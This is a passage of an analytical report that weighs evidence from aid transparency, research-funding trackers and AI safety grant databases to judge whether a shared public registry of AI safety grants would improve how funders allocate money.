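1. A funder publishes a record that is accurate and current enough to use.
2. Someone who is deciding where to send money sees it.
3. It changes what that person believes, for instance about whether a district already has a clinic.
4. The person is free to act on the new belief.
5. The new choice does more good than the old one would have done.

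If each of the last four steps happened half the time, one usable record in 16 would lead to a better decision. That could still be worthwhile, since a record costs little and a grant can be large. But evidence that one step works doesn't show that money moved. *Transparent, Accountable Aid and More Effective Development?* found that the links between aid transparency projects' inputs and their impacts were often "neither articulated nor well-understood".

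IATI mostly fell short on the first two steps, because much of its data was out of date and few of its intended users looked at it. Glennie and colleagues had planned to trace what happened after people in Ghana and Tanzania used the data, but they found so little use that there were "no outcomes to track". They also asked aid specialists elsewhere for examples and collected only a handful. An evaluation like this can miss uses that nobody reported, but the Hewlett Foundation, which commissioned it, had funded IATI and had reason to hope for better results.

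### What politicians did when they saw the data

Seim, Jablonski and Ahlbäck (2020), in *How Information about Foreign Aid Affects Public Spending Decisions*, tested how decision-makers respond to information about aid. They recruited 460 of Malawi's 655 members of parliament and local councillors, and told a random selection of these recruits about the aid projects at schools in their constituencies. Every politician then chose schools to receive supplies paid for by a charity, and a lottery decided which of the chosen schools got them.

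Politicians who had the information were 18% less likely to pick a school that already had aid. The drop was 22–29% where the information was probably new to them. Interviews suggested the politicians wanted to be fair to schools that had received nothing. The researchers found little sign that the information led politicians to favour their own supporters or relatives.

*What Politicians Don't Know Can Hurt You*, a later paper on the same experiment, estimates the effect at about 8%. Jablonski and Seim warn that the sample was too small to detect modest effects reliably, and it would be hard to enlarge because it already included 70% of Malawi's elected politicians. Both papers find an effect in the same direction, but its size is uncertain.

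The experiment also found that politicians who learned which schools were most overcrowded and short of teacher housing were about 13% more likely to choose a school from the neediest quarter. Information about how people near each school had voted made no clear difference. Facts about need therefore seem to have mattered at least as much as facts about other donors' spending, but a grant registry contains only facts about spending.

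The experiment's conditions were unusually favourable because the researchers brought the information to the politicians and gave them something to allocate. A finance minister has to work within existing commitments, and a foundation within its strategy. The experiment also does not show that the new choices were better for pupils, and Seim and colleagues leave open whether spreading supplies more evenly is best for society.

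### Openness, corruption and project quality

Other research looks at how open donors are in general. Honig, Lall and Parks, in *When Does Transparency Improve Institutional Performance?*, studied access-to-information policies, which let outsiders request a donor's documents. They collected success ratings for 20,686 projects that 12 donors funded between 1956 and 2016. They then compared the change in ratings after a donor adopted a policy with the change among projects that no policy covered.

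Project ratings run from 1 to 6 and average 4.2. Adopting a policy raised them by 0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Policies that let people appeal to an independent body when a donor refused a request raised them by 0.29, enough to move a project from the 50th percentile to almost the 60th.

The researchers think that staff take more care when an outsider might force them to disclose a problem. In one case, an activist asked the World Bank's Ankara office for information about a disaster recovery project. She lost two appeals because the records didn't exist, but a staff member said the episode had made the office more careful. The World Bank ruled on 71 appeals between 2010 and mid-2019, and only ten of those rulings came before the project ended. Most of any benefit must therefore come from staff anticipating appeals.

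Donors' own staff produced some of the ratings, so they may have marked their own projects generously. The study also measures how well projects went, not whether donors chose the right ones. Still, its results are a warning for anyone planning a voluntary registry, because openness made a difference only when outsiders could challenge a refusal to release information, which a voluntary registry doesn't let them do.

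Christensen, Nielsen and colleagues (2010) studied aid transparency and corruption in recipient countries before any donor had published to IATI. Transparent donors may prefer less corrupt countries, so the researchers matched similar cases. They found that more transparent aid "appears to lead to lower corruption levels". Matching can correct only for differences that researchers have measured, so the link could still have another cause. The evidence review *Transparency and performance* found little research on what publishing aid data achieves. The research it did find suggested that openness can reduce corruption and costs donors less than answering many separate requests. Less corruption would help more aid reach its intended recipients without changing who those recipients are.

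### Did donors coordinate better?

Donors promised in Paris in 2005 to divide up their work better, but *Donor Coordination and Specialization* found that coordination had weakened and aid remained fragmented, with many donors running separate projects in the same places. This held after allowing for changes in donors' priorities and differences between recipient countries. It suggests that knowing about each other's projects was not enough to make donors divide up the work.

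That study tested a pledge to coordinate, and there seems to be no equivalent test of IATI. According to IATI (2026), researchers have since used its data to map more than 10 million transactions among 2,456 organisations, and they describe a system that is still highly fragmented. The map can't show whether fragmentation would have been worse without IATI.

Donors may also know about an overlap and have reasons to keep it. Devpolicy's *Does fragmentation make aid unpredictable?* (2014) summarises Kiel Institute research that found aid was less predictable where donor-recipient relationships were more fragmented. The researchers suggested that donors like to "fly the flag" in many countries rather than coordinate. A database showing nine other donors in Uganda won't persuade a donor to leave if it wants to be visible there.

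After the 2004 tsunami, 463 organisations ran about 2,200 projects in the Indonesian province of Aceh, according to IATI's *The Costs & Benefits Of Improved Transparency of Aid* (2010). A public database of the projects opened in November 2005, but a year later the provincial capital had received 190% of the money it needed, while some other areas had received less than half. Damaged roads explain part of the gap, and many charities chose the easier places to work. The paper concludes that in the countries hit by the tsunami, sharing information was not enough by itself but helped when donors also had ways to act together, such as pooled funds.

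Reducing overlap between donors isn't always an improvement. *Aid Fragmentation and Effectiveness* (Gehring, Michaelowa and colleagues, 2017) re-examined earlier studies and found that having fewer donors appeared to be harmful in some sectors, including primary education. A funder that sees another donor in a field and moves elsewhere could therefore make things worse.

### The 2009 estimate of costs and benefits

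The only full attempt to estimate IATI's costs and benefits came before it had any data. Matthew Collin, Asma Zubairi, Daniel Nielson and Owen Barder made the estimates in the autumn of 2009 and revised them for an IATI steering committee meeting in April 2010. The table gives their figures, in millions of dollars, for the donors that had signed up to IATI.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
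| One-off cost | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Administrative savings per year | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Less diversion of aid per year | 100 | 800 | 3,000 |
| More predictable aid per year | 300 | 800 | 1,800 |
| Better coordination per year | Not counted | Not counted | 1,800 |
| Better allocation per year | Not estimated | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| Total benefit per year | 403 | 1,608 | 6,610 |

The paper concluded that the investment would pay for itself in less than a day. Its middle figures imply almost two days, which would still be a remarkable return. Nearly all of the estimated benefit depends on two assumptions about how aid would improve.

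One was that transparency would stop officials and others from diverting aid. The researchers estimated that $12 billion a year of the signatories' aid was vulnerable to diversion, that 25% of this went missing, and that transparency would save 30% of the missing money:

$12 billion × 25% × 30% = $900 million

They cut this slightly in the final table to avoid counting the same money twice. The 25% came largely from surveys that followed public money from ministries to schools and clinics. Earlier estimates of the saving ranged from 12% to 74%. The 30% matches the result of an Indonesian experiment in which villages building roads were told that auditors would inspect them, a much stronger deterrent than a database entry. The 74% came from Uganda, where the government printed details of school grants in newspapers and head teachers could see what their schools should receive. IATI's records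 rarely include that kind of local detail.

The other large benefit was predictability. The researchers treated aid as a risky investment and calculated how much less than its face value an investor would pay for it. They put this loss at roughly 14–17% of aid, then assumed that publishing future plans would improve governments' forecasts by as much as 30%. In their example, a government expects 40 and receives 50. If IATI's donors provide half of its aid, their plans bring the forecast 15% closer to the truth:

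40 + (30% × 50% × 10) = 41.5

The researchers acknowledged that these losses were theoretical and that no money had disappeared. They also pointed out that a donor could reduce the loss only if it had reliable plans it wasn't already publishing.

Only the high estimate includes better coordination, because that benefit rested on a less certain assumption, that IATI would reduce coordination failures by about a quarter. The researchers put no figure on better allocation, although it could have been the largest benefit. They cited a study estimating that aid would lift 30 million people a year out of poverty, instead of 16 million, if donors gave it to the poorest and best-governed countries. But they also wrote that there was already plenty of evidence of misallocated aid, and that it had not overcome the political pressures that caused the problem.

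That caution has proved better justified than the figures. Many of the expected benefits depended on tracing money to its final recipient, but a decade later Glennie and colleagues called traceability "non-existent". They also found that aid had barely become more predictable, and the largest donors have since published less about their future spending. Governments had to import the data automatically to get the administrative savings, and few appear to have set this up.

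The estimate of donors' costs was more realistic. Donors told Glennie and colleagues that publishing cost very little once their systems were in place. However, the estimate left out the cost of running IATI itself. Nobody appears to have gone back to measure the benefits, so this doesn't prove that they were zero.

### Trackers of research funding

AI safety funders mostly pay for research and policy work, so the closest comparison is with databases of research grants. Medical funders have several, including G-FINDER, in which the research group Policy Cures Research regularly surveys spending on research into neglected diseases. A survey like this can show long-term trends, but it is less useful to a funder who wants to know what others approved last month.

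Two groups that coordinate research funders, the British UKCDR and the international GloPID-R, launched the COVID-19 Research Project Tracker on 3 April 2020 to publish grant information faster. Staff asked funders to fill in a spreadsheet and searched other funders' websites for grants. One person sorted each project by topic, using research priorities that the World Health Organization had helped to set, and another checked the result. Funders could therefore see what others were paying for long before any results came out.

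By October 2022 the tracker listed 20,006 projects from 351 funders, worth at least $7.4 billion (Bucher, Antonio and colleagues, 2023, *A living mapping review for COVID-19 funded research projects*). Only 175 of the funders disclosed amounts, for 62.3% of the projects. Nine funders in five rich countries accounted for just over half of the projects. The tracker listed 4,827 projects in Britain but 99 in China, although its compilers knew that much more research was under way there.

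These omissions make it hard to identify neglected topics. The tracker listed just 17 projects, with $7.0 million of known funding, on the social and behavioural risks that help viruses jump from animals to people. There might have been a real gap, or the tracker might have missed grants that covered this work. Anyone compiling AI safety grants would face the same problem with any funder that doesn't publish its grants.

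Bucher and colleagues report that people had accessed the tracker more than 41,000 times and that over 30 funders had engaged with the team about using it. They say it informed meetings of both funders' groups, and that some members of those groups launched calls for research in poorer countries. However, they don't identify a call that the tracker prompted or a grant that a funder changed because of it. The share of projects in countries eligible for aid rose only from 16.7% to 16.8% between the last two updates. Those updates were three months apart and late in the pandemic, which is too short a period for a proper test, and the share also depends on which funders had supplied data.

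The tracker's successor, Pandemic PACT, covers a wider range of diseases. Its team is based at Oxford's Pandemic Sciences Institute and works with UKCDR and Cochrane South Africa, according to GloPID-R's *Pandemic PACT*. *Living mapping review of global research funding for infectious diseases*, by Furst, Antonio and colleagues, reports that the database held 20,362 grants from 326 funders in March 2025. Pandemic PACT added 19 more pathogens in August 2025.

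Pandemic PACT (2026) says that its work "has contributed to high-level policy and funding decisions". The team compared British funders' grants with the government's research priorities for pandemics and gave the results to a group of those funders. After the United States announced cuts, the team also analysed how far pandemic research depended on American funding. But Pandemic PACT doesn't name any grant or budget that changed as a result.

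Both trackers have an advantage over IATI because they worked with groups of funders that already met regularly. Their staff could present an analysis at a meeting instead of waiting for somebody to search the database. Decision-makers were therefore more likely to see the information, but there is no public evidence that they spent their money differently.

### How strong is the case for an effect?

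The best argument for publication is that it costs little compared with the spending it covers. IATI spent $4.09 million in 2025, while its data covered $245 billion of spending. It would cover its costs if it added one dollar of value for every $60,000 of that spending. If publishers' costs were ten times IATI's, publication would still need to add only about one dollar for every $5,400. An evaluation could easily miss an improvement that small, especially since officials rarely record what persuaded them to drop a project.

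USAID's office in Senegal used a report based on IATI data when deciding where to scale back, and Sierra Leone's finance ministry used the data to estimate the country's losses from American aid cuts. Together with the Malawi experiment, these cases make it plausible that information about other funders can influence people who have a decision to make.

An effect too small to detect is a weak basis for promising funders that a registry will improve allocation. Where aid data seems to have helped, someone had also used it to answer a particular question. Donors often had enough information to coordinate better but didn't. IATI's 2010 paper cites a study of 15 donors' aid for education, water and other priorities, which found that none of them cooperated when choosing what to fund.

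Publishing grants might also make allocation worse. Glennie and colleagues report that greater scrutiny may be one reason aid officials choose large projects over pilots and risky investments. If so, transparency does change where money goes, but it leaves donors with fewer experiments to learn from.

Most reports of success come from organisations that need funding to maintain their data. IATI collects examples of governments using its data, and Pandemic PACT publishes a list of its own achievements. These reports may still be accurate, since the people who run a database are often the first to hear when somebody finds it useful. They may also not be free to reveal a funder's private discussions. But they have little reason to look for users who read the data and changed nothing, and a funder that likes the project may overstate its influence.

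A more convincing report would name the decision, describe what the funder had planned before it saw the data, and include the funder's confirmation. A tracker could collect this evidence with little effort by asking funders, before they receive an analysis, to list the grants they intend to make, then comparing the list with the grants they actually make. With enough decisions, it could choose at random which ones get the analysis first, as in the Malawi experiment.

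## What is already public about AI safety grants, and what is missing?

Funders have published grant-level records for roughly three-quarters of the money they gave to AI safety in 2025. Most of that total comes from Coefficient Giving's own list. By early November 2026, funders had itemised only about a fifth of the money they expected to give that year. Several databases collect these records, but they can include only what a funder or recipient has disclosed.

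### Trace and the databases before it

Vipul Naik began building the Donations List Website in January 2017. It tracks gifts by foundations and individuals, many of them in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited money. According to *Donations List Website tutorial and request for feedback* by Rice, a contributor to the site, it was still unfinished, and its creators were aiming to launch it at the end of 2019. They updated it on a "somewhat arbitrary" schedule and had filed the same cause under several names. Still, it helped one reader find out who was ultimately paying for their work.

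*OpenBook*'s creator took most of its roughly 4,000 grants from Naik's site, because the data there was good but hard to search, and added a year of newer grants from three large funders. Readers soon found many wrong cause tags, and the Centre for Effective Altruism listed under both British and American spellings. The creator fixed the errors they reported, but planned to spend no more than about three hours a month on updates and expected to have to copy some funders' lists by hand.

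*EA Grants Database* describes another site, which was meant to avoid manual upkeep. It uses only data that funders already publish, and a script updates everything in seconds. A reader still noticed that the site listed no Coefficient Giving grants after September, although the funder's own site had newer ones. The creator fixed the problem. Automatic updates save work, but someone has to check that they still pick up new grants.

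Manifund launched Trace in August 2026. *Announcing Trace* explains that none of these three sites was as comprehensive as Manifund wanted. Manifund still uses Naik's site as a source for Trace and, at his request, warns that he has not fully vetted the data. Trace had 23 sources in late August, including funders' websites, tax returns, recipients' announcements and Manifund's own estimates. Manifund publishes the date of the last update for each source, and these dates all fell within the same five days. Anyone can download the records, reuse them freely or suggest a correction.

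By 1 November, Trace covered $3.5 billion and more than 4,900 grants, up from $2.8 billion and 4,500 at its launch. The additions average about $1.75 million each, nearly three times the earlier average, so they must include some very large grants or lump estimates. Manifund makes these estimates for funders that don't report their giving, because it thinks a guess is more helpful than nothing. It labels them as estimates, which matters to anyone using the total.

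### Coefficient Giving's list

Coefficient Giving is so much larger than other funders that any database depends heavily on what it publishes. In *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, it promises entries for the "vast majority" of grants, typically within a few months. It leaves out a grant in rare cases where publicity could endanger the recipient or make the work much less effective. It sometimes waits for the recipient to announce the grant first, and it may combine similar grants into one entry.

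Until mid-2025, Open Philanthropy wrote a short page about most of its grants. According to its *Our process for publishing grant pages*, communications staff drafted the text, the grant's investigator approved it, and the recipient sometimes reviewed it. A backlog could delay publication. Dropping the pages presumably freed staff for other work, but outsiders now have less information about why the foundation made a grant.

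When a funder is growing this fast, a delay of a few months in publishing grants leaves a lot of money out of the public record. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking reports committing $352 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in August 2026 alone. By the autumn, the foundation's two relevant funds listed 88 grants for 2026, worth $286.9 million in total, less than the August figure.

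Manifund identified three large grants missing from the list: the $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million over two years for the research lab Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Together they come to at least $240 million, about as much as all 75 grants that the foundation's main AI fund listed for the year.

The foundation described all three in its September post, so none is secret. Resolution had announced its grant in July, with more detail than a database entry would normally have. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base grant, part of which is for regranting, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the group needs. A reader would find nothing to count for Resolution in the foundation's list, and the headline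 total includes $52 million that may never be paid.

Coefficient Giving may be waiting until it has paid a grant before listing it. Its *Public Frequently Asked Questions Institutions* asks recipients not to talk about their grants until then, and says the foundation will email them when the news is public. Waiting would be a sensible way to avoid listing grants that fall through, but it would make the list a poor guide to the foundation's latest funding decisions.

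The 2025 list also looks incomplete. Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million that year to technical safety, security and field-building, but the list for its main AI fund totals $324.3 million. The actual gap could be more than $26.7 million if that fund also paid for governance work, which the $351 million seems to exclude. It could also be less, because some field-building grants are in the other fund's list. As with its grants to BlueDot Impact, the foundation's categories make this hard for outsiders to settle.

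### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is potentially a much larger funder. Its first tax return since OpenAI's restructuring valued its stake in the company at $167 billion, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation has approved $1 billion in grants in the past eight months and paid out hundreds of millions, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Only part of this is for AI safety, which the foundation funds through its AI resilience programme.

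In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, "to be shared publicly soon". By 1 November it hadn't published a list of them.

The OpenAI Foundation has been much more open about other programmes. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) named all 163 American nonprofits sharing $50 million to explore uses of AI in their communities. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets but gave only "a few examples" of the projects. The foundation evidently has the staff to publish a full list when it wants to. The AI resilience grants may not have been final, though five months is a long time for grants it was already finalising in June.

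### From complete lists to no list at all

Manifund is the most open funder. It publishes proposals and grants as they happen. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* covers 331 grants worth $5.1 million and includes the reasoning of the people who chose them. Openness is easier for Manifund than for most funders because its applicants know from the start that everything will be public.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes the recipient, amount and funding source of each grant it recommends. In its 2026 main round, Jaan Tallinn was responsible for $34.10 million and Dustin Moskovitz for $29.03 million. The results also show that the fund recommended $31.22 million through its Freedom track, where it had expected to give $2–4 million. Anyone who copied the totals before the fund revised them would need to check them again, though the page warns that details may change.

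BlueDot Impact publishes running totals and a list of recipients, but the two don't match. On 1 November the list of its smaller "rapid grants" had 851 entries worth $2.09 million, while the stated total was 1,181 grants worth $3.50 million. BlueDot publishes no total for its newer seed grants, which can be up to $200,000 each.

The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants for AI safety and related work from 2017 until it closed in August 2026. Its managers used to write public reports explaining their grants. *EA Funds has a public grants database*, an announcement from the group that ran the fund, called these reports excellent but said they took up too much of the managers' time. The group hoped a database would be more current, with entries generally added soon after payment.

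The fund's last written report covers grants up to March 2024, and its database has also fallen behind. In late October 2026, EA Funds was still adding grants from the first quarter of the year. The database lists 700 of the fund's grants, worth $30.6 million, while a chart in EA Funds' website data shows 823 grants worth $35.5 million. The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, had published no grants by 1 November, although it promised a first quarterly report before the end of the year.

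Some of the missing grants are probably private. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported in *April 2023* (2023) that 52 recipients asked the Long-Term Future Fund to leave their grants out of its public report. Those grants were worth $1.41 million, about 12% of the money the fund paid out in the period. The managers published these totals, so readers can at least tell how much is missing.

AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, says it has made more than 150 grants since September 2023, but it has not published a list of them, and its website is a "Coming Soon" page. Manifund's Trace puts the fund's lifetime giving at $47 million and itemises 9% of that, or about $4.2 million. AISTOF has made $4.5 million of grants through Manifund's platform since the start of 2025, so nearly everything known about its individual grants probably comes from that platform. The rest of its giving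 can only be estimated. For 2026, Trace gives an estimate of $25 million, while Manifund's funder bulletin gives a forecast of $40 million, based on private conversations.

Other funders disclose even less about amounts:

- Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors and runs its own funds, says that one of the funds supported 18 organisations in nine months. It publishes no other figure for any single fund.
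- The Astralis Foundation names some recipients but gives no totals on its website. Manifund found its figures in a job advertisement that survived on another site.
- The GTR AI Safety Fund, a German programme with €50 million to spend over three to seven years, gives neither the number nor the size of its grants.
- Schmidt Sciences announced 27 projects and a total of $10 million in early 2025, then added 21 more without a date or a total. Manifund worked out the date from two universities' press releases.

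Schmidt Sciences was also late with the results of two calls for proposals in 2026. Lightcone Commons, a new platform that pools money from several funders, had not yet published results from its first round of about $45 million.

### What tax returns and government pages add

American tax returns can reveal grants that a foundation never announced, but they arrive late. The OpenAI Foundation's return for 2025 lists about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organisations. It became public on 1 December 2026, 11 months after the end of the year it covers. A grant from January 2025 would have been almost two years old by then, long enough for a research group to spend it all and apply for another.

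Many donors don't have to report this way. Inside Philanthropy points out that MacKenzie Scott and the Ballmer Group have excellent public databases, but give through private companies and donor-advised funds (accounts at a charity from which a donor recommends grants). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the databases are complete. American returns are also little help with European funders such as Astralis, Macroscopic and GTR. Anyone compiling a registry has to trust the lists that such funders publish.

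Government pages identify grant recipients more clearly than the sources of their money. Britain's Alignment Project began in July 2025 with more than £15 million. UK AISI, the government institute that runs it, later announced the first 60 recipients and another £12 million. Its page *The Alignment Project* names 16 backers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF, but doesn't state how much each gave. If Trace's single estimate for AISTOF includes its contribution to the project, outsiders can't tell how much to subtract to avoid counting that money twice.

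### Which gaps could a compiler fill?

Most of these problems fall into five groups, and they need different remedies.

| Gap | Example | Amount involved | Who could fill it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never published | GTR AI Safety Fund's grants | Part of €50 million | The funder, or recipients one by one |
| Published late | Coefficient Giving's three missing grants | At least $240 million | A compiler, from announcements |
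| Only a lump sum | AISTOF | About $43 million | The funder |
| Promised or recommended, but unpaid | The conditional part of Resolution's grant | $52 million | The funder or the recipient |
| Anonymous | 52 Long-Term Future Fund grants | $1.41 million | Nobody, but the funder can publish a total |

Delay accounts for far more of the known missing money than anonymity does. A compiler could fill much of the gap caused by delay by reading funders' blogs and recipients' announcements, without anyone's permission. Lump sums are harder to break down into individual grants. Recipients might disclose some of AISTOF's roughly 150 grants, but finding them all this way would take a lot of work, and the compiler wouldn't know when the list was complete.

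Promised money is easy to overcount because a promise usually gets more publicity than its failure. The Long-Term Future Fund recommended $13.0 million in grants but paid $12.16 million in the period that Bergal and colleagues covered. The Navigation Fund, a foundation set up by the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found that the money had apparently never arrived and that the announcement was no longer on the fund's website.

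The amounts in the table are examples, and undisclosed grants can't be totaled. A wealthy person's private gift to a research group won't become public unless the donor or the group mentions it.

### How much of the money is itemised?

Manifund's figures allow a rough estimate for 2025. The low count below includes only funders known to list their grants with amounts. The high count adds Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences, whose websites Trace uses as sources, on the generous assumption that they itemise all their grants.

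| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Itemised, low | Itemised, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409.3 | 409.3 | 409.3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 34.3 | 34.3 | 34.3 |
| Macroscopic | 30.0 | 0 | 30.0 |
| Astralis Foundation | 20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| AISTOF, outside Manifund | 13.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Future of Life Institute | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
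| Manifund | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Total | 591.1 | 457.8 | 497.8 |

The itemised share is therefore between 77% and 84%:

457.8 ÷ 591.1 = 77%

497.8 ÷ 591.1 = 84%

Some of the inputs are weak. Astralis has said only that it deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months, so the $20 million figure assumes it spent evenly over that period. Longview counts as zero, but some of its grants may be public because Trace lists it as a source. Coefficient Giving's figure includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, and excluding it would lower the range to 74–82%. Adding the $26.7 million apparently missing from Coefficient Giving's list would have about the same effect. The table also omits government grants, private gifts and AI companies' spending on their own safety research. Three-quarters is a reasonable round figure for the funders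 that Manifund follows, but the share of all AI safety money must be lower.

Most of the public record depends on Coefficient Giving continuing to publish, because it accounts for 89% of the itemised money in the low count. The other funders itemised only 27% of their giving, or 49% on the generous assumption.

The same calculation for 2026 shows how little a funder can see while the year's decisions are still being made. The 13 funders in Manifund's bulletin expected to give about $1.85 billion between them. By early November the itemised lists of Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Manifund, BlueDot and the Long-Term Future Fund came to about $360 million:

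360 ÷ 1,850 = 19%

The 19% share is a little unfair because it is based on the money expected for the full year, which had two months left. Counting only ten-twelfths of that money raises the share to 23%. Adding Coefficient Giving's three missing grants to the full-year calculation would raise it from 19% to about 32%, and a compiler could copy all three from a blog post.

### Compilers first, and no standard

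By this measure, AI safety compares fairly well with aid. IATI estimates that its data covers nearly two-thirds of official aid, and it too depends on a small number of large publishers. Private foundations in aid are less open. Publish What You Fund's *Philanthropic foundations falling short on local funding transparency* (2025) found that only eight of 26 foundations that had publicly promised to support local organisations published up-to-date grant data. At least five of the 13 funders in Manifund's bulletin publish lists of grants with amounts, although several of those lists are out of date.

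IATI's members agreed on a standard, persuaded organisations to publish in it, and then looked for users. In AI safety, by contrast, people who wanted the information started compiling it, and funders still have no common format. Manifund built Trace because its staff often needed to know how much money an organisation had raised and what a funder was paying for, whereas IATI's founders were designing mostly for other people.

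Another advantage of starting with compilers is that their copies can outlast the publisher. The FTX Future Fund closed when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, but Trace includes its grants, taken from an archived version of the fund's website. If an IATI publisher takes down its file, users may have nothing to update from.

Each compiler has to write code for each funder's website and match the same names all over again. Rice gives an example of the work a standard would save. Naik's site could easily process the grants that the Gates Foundation publishes through IATI, but the foundation's other grants were difficult to separate into individual records. AI can now do more of this work than it could in 2019, but it can't itemise AISTOF's giving from a single total.

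Funders can disclose more about their grants without waiting for a standard. Manifund accepts grant records in any form and formats them itself, so AISTOF could supply most of its missing data in Trace by sending a spreadsheet.

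## Would a shared registry improve how AI safety money is allocated?

A public list of past AI safety grants would probably improve allocation, but only a little. It would show what kinds of work funders already support and help them learn from old decisions. But it would not show who is asking for money, how much they still need or what other funders are about to do, which is mostly what a donor needs to know when choosing between projects.

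People who want better shared data on AI safety funding hope for at least six benefits, and each depends on different information.

| Hoped-for benefit | What past grants show | What else funders would need |
|---|---|---|
| Finding unfunded projects | Almost nothing | Open applications and remaining funding needs |
| Avoiding accidental duplication | Recent overlaps, if funders publish quickly | Grants still under consideration |
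| Seeing neglected areas | Past spending by type of work | Funders' plans |
| Ending waits for another funder to pay | Who usually pays | What each funder would pay, and on what conditions |
| Saving applicants repeated forms | Nothing | A shared application |
| Learning from past grants | Recipients, amounts and dates | Reasons, refusals and results |

### Finding projects without paying twice

A list of past grants leaves out projects that nobody has funded yet, and it is a poor guide to which of the listed projects need more money. For example, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, had raised $238,000 on the platform Manifund. Of that, $135,000 came from four of Manifund's regrantors, who each get a budget to spend on projects they choose. A donor can't tell from these figures what Lightcone raised elsewhere or what it would do with another $50,000.

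Anyone who finds an unfunded project also has to work out whether no funder has seen it or several have looked closely and said no. When the AI researcher Neel Nanda gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship through Manifund, he explained that it had "fallen through the cracks of the existing funding ecosystem", so he wasn't backing something that others had turned down. A newcomer could check whether others had turned a project down only if funders published their refusals, which most would probably rather not do.

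Accidental duplication happens when a project asks two funders for the same $100,000 and both say yes. Preventing this requires very current data, because BlueDot Impact decides on its rapid grants in five days on average, while Coefficient Giving can take months to list a grant. Asking applicants is simpler, since only they are sure to know about both grants. According to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, the funding platform did this in its first round, asking applicants to update their pages if they received money from anyone else during the round.

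Funders sometimes support the same work deliberately. Five of Manifund's regrantors gave a total of $365,000 to the research group Forethought in February 2026, and each could see the others' grants. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) describes how the fund split the cost of one researcher's project with another fund because part of his work suited each of them. In the same round, it supported the nonprofit Ought partly because Ought got almost all its money from two sources and wanted more sources. A registry showing those two sources would have given a third funder a reason to contribute.

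Nobody seems to have measured how often AI safety funders pay for the same thing by accident, so preventing it could save little money.

### Neglected areas and old decisions

Records of past grants are most useful for showing where money has gone. If funders coded their grants by type of work, a donor could see that governance research received a tenth as much as technical research, or that nobody was funding work in a particular country. The donor would then know which areas to ask about, but low spending doesn't prove that an area deserves more, since funders may have looked and found nothing worth supporting.

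A gap in last year's grants may also be about to close. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) invites proposals on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. Astralis and Macroscopic expect to give around $10 million through this call. A donor who relied on records of 2025 grants could easily move into the same area just as that money arrived.

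Calls for proposals are the closest thing in AI safety to the forward-looking budgets that aid donors promised. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) goes further by listing initiatives it wants founders to start. According to Manifund, the funding on offer ranges from $200,000 to more than $200 million. The list gives other funders a good idea of what Coefficient Giving wants to support, but not of how much it will spend on each initiative.

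Published plans can also be badly wrong. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give $14–28 million in its 2026 main round and recommended $63 million. The newer platform Lightcone Commons expected to distribute $15–25 million in its first round, then raised that estimate to about $45 million. Longview Philanthropy wrote in its hiring materials that it aimed to move $200 million in 2026, but has since taken the page down. A registry that copied these plans would have to date each one and keep checking it.

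Funders rarely publish the information needed to learn from past grants. Supporters of regranting value the early $143,000 stake in Timaeus at 53 times the original sum because of the $160 million grant that followed its merger, but that multiple measures success at raising money. A database of grants can't show whether the research made AI safer.

Readers can compare the reasons that Manifund's regrantors gave with what happened. Refusals are just as important, because if a funder's rejected applicants do as well as its successful ones, its choices aren't adding much value. grantmaking.ai made most of its applications public, so anyone could check in two years what became of the people it turned down. That would be more informative than a list of winners, although only the winners have to publish quarterly updates.

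### When every funder wants to pay last

Investors compete to get into a promising company early, because they get a larger share for the same money. Lightcone Commons points out that donors have the opposite incentive. If someone else funds a project first, a donor has more money left for the things that only that donor cares about.

A list of past grants doesn't stop funders from waiting for each other to pay, and it might make the problem worse. Suppose a project needs $200,000, and two funders would each pay the whole sum if they had to. Each does better by waiting for the other, but if both wait too long, the staff take other jobs. A funder who can see that somebody else always pays for interpretability research has a reason to hold back.

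To end the wait, funders have to reveal what they would pay and agree on how to share the cost. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) explains how the platform Habryka runs does this. Each funder ranks projects and enters how much it would give each one. When two funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets until they reach the lower of their two limits. The funder with the higher limit pays the rest.

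For example, Funder A has $10 million for the round and would give a project up to $100,000. Funder B has $5 million and would give it up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 two to one, and B adds the last $50,000:

A pays 2/3 × $100,000 = $66,667

B pays 1/3 × $100,000 + $50,000 = $83,333

If one funder changes its budget or choices, the others can respond, and the round ends only when every funder has approved its own allocations. Funders then have two months to pay, and Lightcone Commons bars any that don't from future rounds.

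The platform also protects early funders. If someone with a budget for immediate grants gives a project $10,000 between rounds, the first $10,000 the project wins in the next round repays that budget. Without this rule, funding a project early would just save the other funders money.

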